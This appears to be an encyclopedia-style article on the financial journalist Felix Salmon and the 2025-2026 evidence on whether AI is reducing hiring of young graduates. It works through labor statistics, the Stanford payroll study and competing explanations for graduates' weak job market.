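# Felix Salmon on AI, jobs and the hiring of young graduates

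## Felix Salmon's journalism and his discussions of automation before 2025

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist, a senior writer at Bloomberg News and the host of Slate Money, a weekly podcast on business and finance. Since 2025 he has followed the dispute over whether artificial intelligence is reducing the number of jobs for young graduates. Some AI executives expect AI to eliminate a large share of entry-level white-collar jobs. Skeptics attribute the weak job market for graduates to other causes. The dispute is partly about statistics that are easy to misread, and partly about how far to trust people who sell AI or run companies that are cutting staff.

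Salmon studied art history and mathematics at the University of Glasgow and moved to the United States in 1997. He blogged about finance for Reuters from 2009 to 2014, spent several years at the media company Fusion, and became chief financial correspondent at the news site Axios in August 2018. Roush (2025), in *Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon is departing*, reported in mid-May that he would leave at the end of the month. Bloomberg News hired him that autumn, according to *Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer* (Roush, 2025). He has hosted Slate Money since 2014. His book on the economy after the pandemic, *The Phoenix Economy: Work, Life, and Money in the New Not Normal*, came out in 2023.

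Some of Salmon's best-known early work was about formulas and machines that had taken over from human judgment. His 2009 cover story in Wired was about the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to estimate how likely many loans were to default together. In 2010 he explained high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, for the same magazine. He was also wary of forecasts. In 2007 he argued that defaults on subprime mortgages could in theory spread through bundled loans and freeze the credit markets, but said nobody could predict this from first principles. The same distinction could apply to forecasts of mass unemployment from AI, because a coherent explanation of how AI could replace workers doesn't show when jobs would be lost or how many.

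After the 2008 financial crisis, Salmon took a broadly Keynesian view of unemployment. He wanted more federal stimulus, arguing that the government could borrow cheaply and that the benefits of better infrastructure and more public hiring far outweighed the cost. This remedy is based on the view that people lack work because spending is too low. Weak demand is still a rival explanation whenever people blame automation for a slowdown in hiring.

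In 2021 Salmon reported an estimate that $400 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits had gone to fraudulent claims. The only source for the figure was a company that sells fraud prevention to state governments, and other journalists criticized him for publishing such a large figure without corroboration. Anyone reporting on AI and jobs faces a similar problem, because many of the most quoted forecasts come from people who sell AI.

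### Robots in 2019, chatbots by 2022

Slate Money first discussed automation through science fiction. On August 15, 2015, according to the episode list in mypodcastdata's *Slate Money*, Salmon and his co-hosts Cathy O'Neil and Jordan Weissmann talked to Manu Saadia, who was about to publish a book on the economics of Star Trek. Among other things, they asked whether society could ever reach post-scarcity, where goods are so abundant that people no longer need wages to get them.

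Salmon, Emily Peck and Anna Szymanski also discussed the threat of robots taking people's jobs in Slate's *The Robopocalypse Edition*. Slate gives no date, but the episode probably went out in the second half of October 2019. The hosts also covered the tax software TurboTax and a Vanity Fair article about Wall Street supposedly profiting from the chaos of Donald Trump's presidency, and Naked Capitalism's *Links 10/18/19* (2019) include a long investigation of TurboTax. The episode is weak evidence of what Salmon thought, because the published description names the topic and the speakers but doesn't attribute an argument to any of them. The title could as easily be a joke as a prediction.

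For much of the next three years the podcast had the opposite problem to discuss, a labor shortage. As late as September 2022, Salmon, Peck and Elizabeth Spiers devoted a segment to the reasons for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and the three hosts discussed it in their December 10 episode. In February 2023 they talked about Microsoft's attempt to rebuild its Bing search engine around AI.

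On April 1, 2023, during a wave of layoffs, the hosts and Kevin Delaney, a co-founder of the workplace publication Charter, discussed whether layoffs solve the problems that chief executives say they solve. Although the episode wasn't about AI, it has aged better than any other from this period. Two years later executives were citing AI as the reason for cuts, which made the question much more pressing.

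Both the kind of work at risk and the cost of adopting the technology changed between the robots of 2019 and the chatbots of 2022. A company that wants warehouse robots has to buy them, install them and often rearrange the building. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) points out that much of what generative AI requires, such as data, computing power and cloud services, is already in place. For many users it is just a new app or website, so businesses can deploy it quickly. The report warns that the disruption will reduce the productivity gains if displaced workers do not move promptly into tasks at least as productive as their old ones. Workers had decades to adjust to earlier automation, so that reassuring history may be a poor guide to the pace of this change.

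Salmon, Peck and Spiers discussed AI and robotics at greater length on the technology podcast Big Technology (2024), in an episode published on May 8, 2024. They covered the economics and social effects of both technologies, including the costs facing OpenAI and Tesla and the companies' possible ways forward, and then the debate over raising the retirement age. Big Technology presents the conversation as the joint view of its three guests, so it can't be used to attribute a forecast about jobs to Salmon. Their emphasis on cost was sensible, though, because an employer gains from replacing a worker with AI only if the software and the time people spend checking and correcting it cost less than the worker's pay for the same output.

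Salmon also covered AI in his financial reporting. His Axios author page, *Felix Salmon*, lists a May 19, 2025 article on how AI could end the boom in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. The article appeared in his last two weeks at the site, and that same month he discussed a warning about entry-level jobs on Slate Money.

### How to count graduates without jobs

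Arguments about AI and graduates rely heavily on two statistics. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of everyone in a group who has a job, whether or not the rest are looking. One can improve while the other worsens for the same group.

The table starts with 100 hypothetical graduates, of whom 76 work, 4 are looking for work and 20 are doing neither, perhaps because they are studying, ill or caring for a child. The unemployment rate leaves out the 20, so it is 4 in 80, or 5%. The employment ratio is 76%. The table then makes one change at a time.

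| What happens | Working | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Employment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 76 | 4 | 20 | 5.0% | 76% |
| The 4 stop looking | 76 | 0 | 24 | 0% | 76% |
| The 4 find jobs | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 80% |
| 5 of the 20 start looking | 76 | 9 | 15 | 10.6% | 76% |
| 6 workers leave for graduate school | 70 | 4 | 26 | 5.4% | 70% |

Unemployment falls to zero whether the four job-seekers all find work or all give up looking, but the employment ratio rises only if they find work. The unemployment rate can also more than double without any job losses if people who weren't looking for work start to apply. The employment ratio can mislead too, because it falls when people leave work for graduate school, whether they are avoiding a bad job market or had always planned to go.

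The unemployment rate and the employment ratio don't measure the quality of a job, so a law graduate serving coffee counts as employed in both. If AI pushed graduates from office jobs into café jobs, both statistics could stay the same while entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes separate figures for recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. A common measure based on these figures is the recent-graduate gap, which is the overall unemployment rate minus the rate for recent graduates. A negative gap means that recent graduates are faring worse. For example, if unemployment is 4% overall and 5% among recent graduates, the gap is minus one percentage point. The measure is useful because it doesn't change when a recession raises both rates equally.

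The gap can still mislead. If layoffs in construction pushed the overall unemployment rate from 4% to 6% while the rate for graduates stayed at 5%, the gap would go from minus one percentage point to plus one, but graduates would be no better off. A negative gap also doesn't identify a cause. When companies of all kinds hire less, for whatever reason, people who already have jobs mostly keep them and people looking for a first job suffer most. Graduates would do badly in that market even if chatbots didn't exist.

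### What AI exposure measures

To get closer to a cause, researchers compare occupations by their AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. They usually break an occupation into tasks and judge whether AI could perform or speed up each one. If AI could help with 60% of what paralegals do, the occupation is highly exposed. A law firm might respond by employing fewer paralegals, or by keeping them all and taking on cases that used to be too expensive to pursue. The exposure score is the same in both cases, so a high score indicates where to look for job losses but is not evidence that they have occurred.

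In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) stress that an earlier round of automation had opposite outcomes for accounting clerks and inventory clerks, although computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Software did the accounting clerks' simpler work and left them the harder problems, so the job came to require more expertise. Their pay rose and their employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over much of the work that had required skill. More people could do what remained, so the job became easier to enter and less well paid.

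The accounting case is probably more worrying for new graduates. Employers tend to give beginners the simple tasks, partly because beginners learn from them. If AI takes over those tasks, experienced staff may do very well while entry-level jobs disappear. An average across the occupation could hide this, so a convincing test has to separate workers by age or experience as well as by exposure to AI.

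Analysts also apply the measure to whole industries. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis of output per employee across the US economy by Morgan Stanley economists led by Michael Gapen. The 25% of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2.4% growth in productivity over the four quarters to the end of 2025, up from 0.7 points a year earlier. Fortune took this as a sign that AI is making workers more productive and is not destroying jobs. The productivity claim is plausible, although exposed industries may have been growing for other reasons. But these figures don't show whether AI is destroying jobs, because output per employee rises both when a company produces more with the same staff and when it produces the same amount with fewer.

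### Why hiring can fall without layoffs

Whether productivity gains reduce employment depends largely on demand. In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, the economist Alex Bick explains that more productive workers typically earn more because they create more value, but that a firm may end up with a smaller staff if its productivity keeps rising and demand for its products hardly grows. A firm needs fewer workers when output per worker grows faster than sales.

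A firm can reach the lower number without dismissing anyone. For example, a company with 1,000 employees might lose 100 a year to resignations and retirements, and hire 100 replacements to stay the same size. If AI raises output per worker by 10% while sales grow by only 4%, the company needs about 945 people. It has 900 after the usual departures, so it hires 45. Its workforce has shrunk by a little over 5%, which few outsiders would notice, but its hiring has fallen by 55%. If sales had grown by 15% instead, it would have needed 1,045 people and hired 145.

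In this example, existing employees keep their jobs. The whole adjustment falls on applicants, and nearly all recent graduates are applicants. Displacement therefore has to cover openings that would have existed without AI as well as jobs that people lose. This makes it hard to measure, because layoff figures don't include vacancies that managers decided not to advertise. To estimate how many there were, an economist has to work out how much the company would have hired without AI.

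Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen described this sequence in May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), their column for Axios, where Salmon then worked. In their scenario, business leaders who see the savings from AI "stop opening up new jobs, stop backfilling existing ones" and only afterwards replace the workers they have. That October, another *Behind the Curtain* column (2025) named JPMorgan and Walmart among companies that planned to slow their hiring and cited AI as a reason.

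## May 2025: a warning about entry-level jobs and Salmon's response

On May 28, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He was speaking to VandeHei and Allen for their Axios column. Salmon was in his last week at Axios but did not conduct the interview.

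US unemployment was then a little over 4%, or about 7 million people. It had peaked at 10% in 2009, so the bottom of Amodei's range would match the worst of the Great Recession. The top would mean about 34 million people out of work.

The predicted loss of entry-level jobs wouldn't by itself cause the predicted rise in unemployment. Suppose one job in ten is an entry-level white-collar job. If half of those disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 9%. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would have to eliminate one job in six across the whole economy, including many that experienced people hold. The column does describe losses throughout technology, finance, law and consulting, with beginners hit hardest.

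Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so it is hard to judge the warning's accuracy. The five years end in May 2030. Newport writes in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs* that some AI company leaders have since started to pull back from talk of automation.

### Amodei's reasoning

Amodei expected AI models to match people at more and more tasks. Companies would then stop using AI to help their employees and start using it to replace them, and many would do so at about the same time because the savings would be obvious.

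Amodei had good grounds for expecting better models. Anthropic had just released Claude 4, which could write code at close to a human level. He had much less evidence that AI would switch from helping workers to replacing them. Anthropic's own research found that people were using its models mainly for augmentation, meaning that the AI helped someone do a job rather than doing it for them. Amodei thought this would change in "as little as a couple of years or less", as companies adopted agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The usage data available in May 2025 didn't yet support this prediction about how employers would behave.

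VandeHei and Allen also cited recent layoffs as signs that the change had begun. Microsoft was cutting 6,000 people, about 3% of its staff, while Walmart was cutting 1,500 corporate jobs and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike 500. These cuts total 8,000, whereas US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Of the three companies, VandeHei and Allen quote only CrowdStrike as citing AI. Many of the people leaving Microsoft were engineers, but the columnists don't say that they were beginners. They also note that Meta announced a 5% cut shortly after Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would soon do the work of a mid-level engineer. Meta expected to have that software later in the year, so it can hardly have been doing the work of the people who were leaving.

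More usefully, VandeHei and Allen disclosed that managers at Axios had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it. A rule like this can reduce hiring immediately, even where AI can't do the work, because some managers will fail to make the case or won't bother to try. VandeHei and Allen believed that nearly every chief executive was doing the same or soon would be, based on conversations with scores of them, but they didn't estimate how many vacancies were lost.

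Amodei also described a future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" and 20% of people have no job. Five years of such growth would make the economy about 61% larger. If unemployment rose from 4% to 20% over the same period, a sixth fewer people would be working, so output per worker would have to nearly double. A change that large would be obvious in the productivity statistics. It hadn't appeared by May 2025, which counts against the idea that the process was already well under way, but not against a forecast for 2028 or 2030.

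Critics told Amodei that he was hyping his product. They had a point, since software that can replace a junior analyst is worth more to a customer than software that only helps one, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's models. He answered that the producers of the technology had a duty to be honest about it, and that skeptics should consider what would happen if the warnings were right. He also proposed a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue, which the government would redistribute, and pointed out that it would cost him money.

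The proposal is weak evidence of sincerity, because suggesting a tax costs nothing until a legislature takes it up. According to the column, the tax could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion in a year at 3% would require AI companies to have sales of about $33 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. Even over ten years, it would require average sales of $3.3 trillion a year. The estimate therefore assumes the same extraordinary growth as the jobs forecast and can't separately support it.

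### Derek Thompson's three explanations

The warning attracted attention partly because graduates were already having trouble. The unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.8%, and the New York Fed said conditions for them had "deteriorated noticeably". Derek Thompson had written about the figures a month earlier in The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market*, reporting that the recent-graduate gap had just hit its lowest point in at least four decades of records.

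Recent graduates' unemployment rate was higher after the 2008 crisis than in 2025, but the rate for other workers was higher still at that time. The situation in 2025 was unusual because graduates were doing badly while the overall rate was low. For most of the previous 40 years, they had been less likely than other workers to be unemployed, sometimes much less likely.

Thompson considered three explanations and thought each might be partly true. One was that the job market for newcomers had never fully recovered from the pandemic, or even from the Great Recession. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told him that for at least ten years young people had been finding it harder to get jobs. When inflation returned, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and technology companies were among the hardest hit. Programmers' share of job advertisements on Indeed had fallen by more than half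 since 2022.

Thompson's next possible explanation was that a degree had come to give less of an advantage. Research at the San Francisco Fed found that the gap in lifetime earnings between college and high-school graduates stopped widening around 2010, and the share of online job advertisements asking for a degree had also fallen. A degree still paid off on average. Its declining advantage could help explain why the recent-graduate gap had been shrinking for years, but a change that began around 2010 is a poor explanation for a deterioration within a few months.

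AI was the last of the three. Deming observed that generative AI is good at the office work young graduates do, such as reading and synthesizing information and producing reports and presentations. Thompson imagined a consulting firm realizing that five 22-year-olds with ChatGPT could do the work of 20. It would then need four times as much work to keep hiring at its old rate. He also suggested that spending on AI infrastructure might be crowding out spending on new staff. In that case, AI would be reducing the hiring of graduates without doing any of their work.

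He was skeptical that AI had already had a large effect. Productivity wasn't surging, and in a New York Fed survey from 2024 companies reported that AI was having a negligible effect on their hiring. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was already some months old and the models were improving quickly. Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, told Thompson that she saw no clear evidence of displacement yet. She thought employers worried about profits were reluctant to hire beginners who need time to learn. A few weeks later Aneesh Raman, another LinkedIn executive, warned in the New York Times that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". LinkedIn has better data on hiring than almost any other company, but two of its senior people gave the public quite different impressions of what was happening.

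The hardest problem was timing, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and ChatGPT appeared that November. Technology companies are sensitive to interest rates and were also early users of AI, so both explanations predict fewer openings for young programmers from late 2022 onward, and a chart of graduate unemployment can't be used to distinguish between them.

### What employers told Kevin Roose

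Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, thought the official figures missed most of what was happening. On May 30, two days after the Amodei interview, he published *For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here* (Roose, 2025), which drew on months of conversations with executives, economists and young job-seekers. One technology executive had stopped hiring software engineers below a mid-level grade that usually requires three to seven years of experience. Another said his start-up employed one data scientist for work that had taken a team of 75 at his previous company. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, was hearing from employers that they no longer needed marketing analysts, finance analysts or research assistants.

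The engineering example is more persuasive because it describes a hiring decision and gives a reason for it. The comparison with the team of 75 involves two different companies, and a start-up rarely needs everything a larger business needs. Both executives are anonymous and work in technology, so they may be reliable about their own companies but still tell us little about banks or hospitals.

Roose also cited the research firm Oxford Economics, which found that unemployment among recent graduates was heavily concentrated in technical fields such as finance and computer science. The firm saw "signs" that AI was displacing entry-level positions at higher rates. A slump in technology hiring would produce much the same pattern in computer science, so the finding is consistent with Roose's explanation but doesn't rule out Thompson's first one.

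Roose gave a technical reason to expect software jobs to go first. Developers train AI systems by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, which works best when success is easy to check. Code can be checked by running it, but there is no such test for a marketing plan. Roose accepted that Amodei's timeline "could be wildly off" if creative and open-ended work proved harder to automate, or if companies outside technology were slower to adopt AI. He also reported that most economists saw several causes behind graduates' unemployment, including a hiring slowdown at big technology companies and uncertainty about President Trump's economic policies.

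He worried that some companies were moving too early. The Swedish payments company Klarna had announced that chatbots were replacing its customer service agents, then went back to hiring people after customers complained. Its reversal shows that an executive's announcement isn't proof that AI can do a job, but applicants still can't take a job that a company has closed by mistake.

Roose also worried that companies might stop training beginners just because they expected entry-level jobs to disappear. Amodei's forecast could then reduce hiring even if it was wrong about the technology. A few years later, fewer people would be ready for senior positions, and employers might see that shortage as another reason to automate.

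### Salmon on Slate Money, May to August 2025

Salmon and his co-hosts Emily Peck and Elizabeth Spiers discussed the subject on May 31, in a Slate Money episode called *Pay Offs & Lay Offs*. The episode's date and subject don't show whether he believed the forecast. He had been wary of forecasts before and might have doubted this one, but his articles on automated finance gave him no reason to think office work was safe from software.

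The evidence available that week supported only the fairly modest claim that AI had begun to reduce hiring of beginners at some technology companies, because executives there were describing it. Nobody could show that AI was the main reason for the 5.8%. Blaming the economy alone also went too far, since the fall in technology hiring fitted both explanations. Comparing young and older workers in the same exposed occupations could have helped to separate the two, but nobody had yet published such a comparison for the period since ChatGPT.

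Salmon's podcast, Slate Money, gave the topic little direct attention over the rest of the summer. TuneIn's episode descriptions from mid-June to the end of August don't mention AI's effect on employment. On June 14 the hosts discussed runaway valuations of AI companies, as Meta spent billions on the technology and Elon Musk's xAI raised money. Those valuations bear on jobs because replacing paid staff is one way AI companies might earn enough to justify them. A week later the hosts listened to an AI imitation of their show, which they had made with a listener's help.

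On August 2 they discussed a very weak jobs report, which the description links to tariffs, not AI. The day before, hours after the report came out, Trump had fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that produces it. On August 9 the hosts talked about the damage to official statistics. This mattered to anyone studying AI's effect on employment, because the bureau also produces the unemployment rate.

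Other writers were still arguing about the cause. The economist Brad DeLong blamed uncertainty about government policy, according to Fortune (2025). Companies that can't predict tariffs or regulations put off large decisions, including hiring. This hurts people starting their careers most because they depend on a steady flow of openings. The argument doesn't explain why programmers had been in trouble since 2022, well before those policies.

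Nolan (2025), in *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads*, reported on August 8 that more than 10,000 US job cuts that year were directly linked to automation. That is about 1,400 a month over seven months, or roughly one in a thousand of all layoffs. Nolan also reported that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, told staff there would be no new hires for work AI could do. The count of job cuts leaves out vacancies lost to such rules, so it probably greatly understates the effect on graduates.

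Later that month, a Stanford study of payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), provided the missing comparison by age. Its November version found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 6% since late 2022. In 2026 the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already Here* attributed much of the previous year's weakness to "just a mediocre economy". Economists were still divided that August, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

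## August 2025 to December 2026: the evidence on young graduates' jobs

Salmon does not appear to have published an article on graduate hiring since August 2025. On Slate Money in the spring of 2026 he mostly discussed AI as a financial subject, according to TuneIn's episode descriptions. The topics included OpenAI's $122 billion investment round, Alphabet's revenue from AI computing and the boom in chips. Emily Peck conducted the podcast's only interview about AI and employment between mid-March and late May, with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He explained how to avoid an "AI job apocalypse" by designing the technology to collaborate with workers instead of automating their jobs.

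Economists meanwhile had far better data than in May 2025. Most of the argument since then has been about one study.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The current version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The sample is large enough to compare young and middle-aged bookkeepers, for example, while household surveys usually interview too few of either.

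The economists divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by language models. They then tracked employment in each group by age. Experienced workers serve as a comparison group. If weak demand were hurting software companies, for example, employment should also be falling among programmers in their forties.

In August 2025 the economists reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no comparable decline for older workers. The decline is relative to less exposed jobs, and some of the difference came from growth in those jobs. The sample also includes young people without degrees, so the figure doesn't apply only to graduates. Time covered the study the same day under the heading "Economists Say AI is Harming the Labor Market for Young People".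 The heading overstated the finding, because the study can't show that AI caused employment in exposed and unexposed jobs to diverge.

The 13% was an estimate after controlling for each firm's overall hiring. If a software company cut its young staff by 20% across all jobs and a hospital expanded its young staff by 10% across all jobs, both for reasons unrelated to AI, the control is meant to keep those changes out of the estimate.

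| Young workers | Exposed jobs, before | Exposed jobs, after | Less exposed jobs, before | Less exposed jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Hospital | 20 | 22 | 80 | 88 |
| Both | 100 | 86 | 100 | 104 |

Across the two employers, exposed jobs end up 17% behind less exposed ones only because most of them were at the company that shrank. Within each employer there is no difference, so the control would reduce the estimate to zero. If the software company had instead cut exposed jobs by 30% and other jobs by 10%, there would still be a gap within the company that a general slowdown there couldn't explain.

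The control for company-wide changes doesn't rule out every cause other than AI. A company might decide that it hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic, or move their work abroad, and the control wouldn't account for either because they affect some of the company's occupations more than others. The control can also hide a real effect of AI. If savings from AI led a company to freeze all junior hiring, the control would remove that effect as if it were an ordinary slowdown.

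### The August 2026 update

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the shortfall at 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110.

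By the new measure, the gap grew substantially in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The 19% isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 13%, because the new measure doesn't control for firms' hiring.

The estimates that do control for firms' hiring have become less reliable. The economists improved the way they matched jobs to occupations and filled in missing job codes, then repeated their original test with the same rules for choosing firms. The new estimate for the most exposed group is a decline of about 5%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An appendix to *Canaries in the Coal Mine* puts the earlier estimate at about 11%, slightly below the headline 13%. The next most exposed group still shows a decline of about 12%, and looser rules for choosing firms give a statistically significant decline of nearly 7% for the most exposed group. These results don't refute the study,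 but the estimate that best separated AI's effect from a general slowdown is now weaker than the result in the headlines.

The raw data show more clearly that fewer young people are getting into exposed jobs. Those already in them aren't losing them more often, as departures fell after 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. Base salaries have hardly diverged between the two groups, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed professions.

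There is also no sign of mass unemployment. Employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reported for ADP that employment in this age group was 1.3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, while employment of all ages in highly exposed occupations was up 0.1%.

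The economists also compared occupations by how people use AI in them, using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but showed no consistent decline where people mostly used it as an aid. The association between this kind of automation and falling employment was strongest at ages 22 to 25, much weaker at 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, so this is probably the best evidence that AI is involved. But the data cover only users of one company's models, and the tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to send abroad or simplify in other ways.

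One possible mechanism is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job, and beginners mostly have book knowledge. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, defended his earlier remark that if he were running it today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI systems over 20 economists. His choice is hypothetical, though, and the payroll data give the theory only modest support. Occupations that rely on formal knowledge had weaker growth in young workers' employment, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

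Job advertisements also suggest that the problem is a shortage of openings. An article from Ohio State University (2026) cites figures from Handshake, a job-search platform for students, where entry-level and internship postings fell by 15% in 2025 and applications per posting rose by 26%. These figures imply that total applications rose by only about 7%, so most of the extra competition came from the fall in postings. The figures don't show why employers advertised fewer jobs.

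### Unemployment and household surveys

The New York Fed put the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, a recent-graduate gap of minus 1.6 percentage points. The graduates' rate had been 5.8% in spring 2025 and 5.7% that December, so it was no higher after a year in which the Stanford measure had worsened noticeably.

Both can be right if young people who can't get exposed jobs are settling for less exposed ones, such as shop or warehouse work. The small fall in young people's total employment at ADP's clients fits this explanation.

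In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They focused on June to August 2026, reasoning that unemployment among new graduates is especially high in summer and that AI use at work might by then be widespread enough to have an effect. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. For example, if unemployment rose by one percentage point among recent graduates and by 0.7 points among older ones, only the remaining 0.3 points would need an explanation specific to recent graduates.

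Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase compared with those groups or with previous summers. They then added people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. This raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but they again found no significant increase in 2026. That is good evidence against the suspicion that discouraged graduates are disappearing from the statistics. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, which a survey of this size could miss, or one that had built up gradually over the previous summers.

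Their test also can't detect graduates settling for worse jobs. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, points out that many graduates have long started out as junior office workers who take minutes, pass on messages and draft presentations. These jobs never required much of what a degree teaches, but AI can now do a lot of the work.

The job market is weak for other young workers as well as graduates. Strohl, who directs Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, gives an unemployment rate of 4.8% for recent graduates in June 2025 and 7.4% for all workers aged 22 to 27. His figure for graduates is one percentage point below the New York Fed's for that spring, which is a reason not to read much into any single month. A degree still protects young people from unemployment, though less than it used to, as the Roosevelt Institute argues. That decline is a problem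 whether or not AI contributes to it.

Another survey raises doubts about how far the Stanford results apply outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed in the payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reports a gap of only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

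ADP's payroll data and the survey give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where exposed jobs for young people fell behind the least exposed jobs by 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The two sources differ most on education, health care and public administration. In those fields, exposed jobs for young people grew 24.5 points faster than the least exposed jobs in the survey, but 7.4 points slower in the payroll data. Hospitals, schools and government offices may therefore have hired some of the young people whom banks and software companies were no longer hiring.

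The Stanford economists reply that in 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Without the weights, the survey's gap increases from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which removes less than a quarter of the discrepancy. They also cite Census Bureau research on administrative records that found a similar pattern by age and industry, but they warn against applying their own numbers to the whole economy. The warning is justified, because there is good evidence of a decline among young people in white-collar industries but poor evidence of one among young people in general.

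Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that AI wasn't disrupting the whole labor market more than the internet or personal computers had, according to MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs*. They attributed recent graduates' difficulties to problems in particular sectors. The finding about the whole market is compatible with the Stanford study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a sharp fall in their employment would barely show in the total.

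### Do companies that buy AI hire fewer beginners?

Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, told OPB that the companies using AI most are not hiring fewer entry-level workers, which they should be doing if AI were replacing those workers. He cited a study of more than 21,000 US firms from early 2021 to early 2026 by Ramp, which makes financial software, and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. In the two years after adopting AI, the companies that spent most on it increased their number of entry-level employees by 12%.

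This counts against the view that buying AI usually means hiring fewer beginners. It is less informative about the labor market as a whole, because a company that is growing quickly has both more money for software and more need for staff. It may also be growing by taking business from competitors, which then hire less even though they bought no AI.

The Stanford economists couldn't run the same test because ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so they grouped states by how heavily residents use Claude instead. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lowest use. That favors an AI explanation, but the states with the heaviest use probably also have more technology companies, which had other reasons to cut back.

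### What the two sides still dispute

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that young graduates' unemployment began to diverge from everyone else's around April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The payroll data partly support him. Young people in the occupations most exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that entire gain by November 2022 and have lost about 17 points more since.

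The Stanford economists argue that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. It didn't, so something else must have been at work after 2022. But the decline averaged roughly five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. If AI took over as the cause, the pace of the decline didn't obviously change. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The data support him on that, but they reveal little about the cause.

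Economists at Google blamed interest rates. The Stanford group tested this using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate increases. Adjusting for this changed the relative decline for the most exposed young workers only from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. The estimates come from before 2020 and mainly capture industries that produce goods, so they may understate the effect on software and other office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and started to fall, which is more persuasive evidence against the Google economists' explanation.

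Earlier overhiring by technology companies explains even less of the decline. Excluding computer occupations leaves the decline essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Overhiring may still account for much of the decline among young programmers, but it doesn't explain the pattern across the other exposed occupations.

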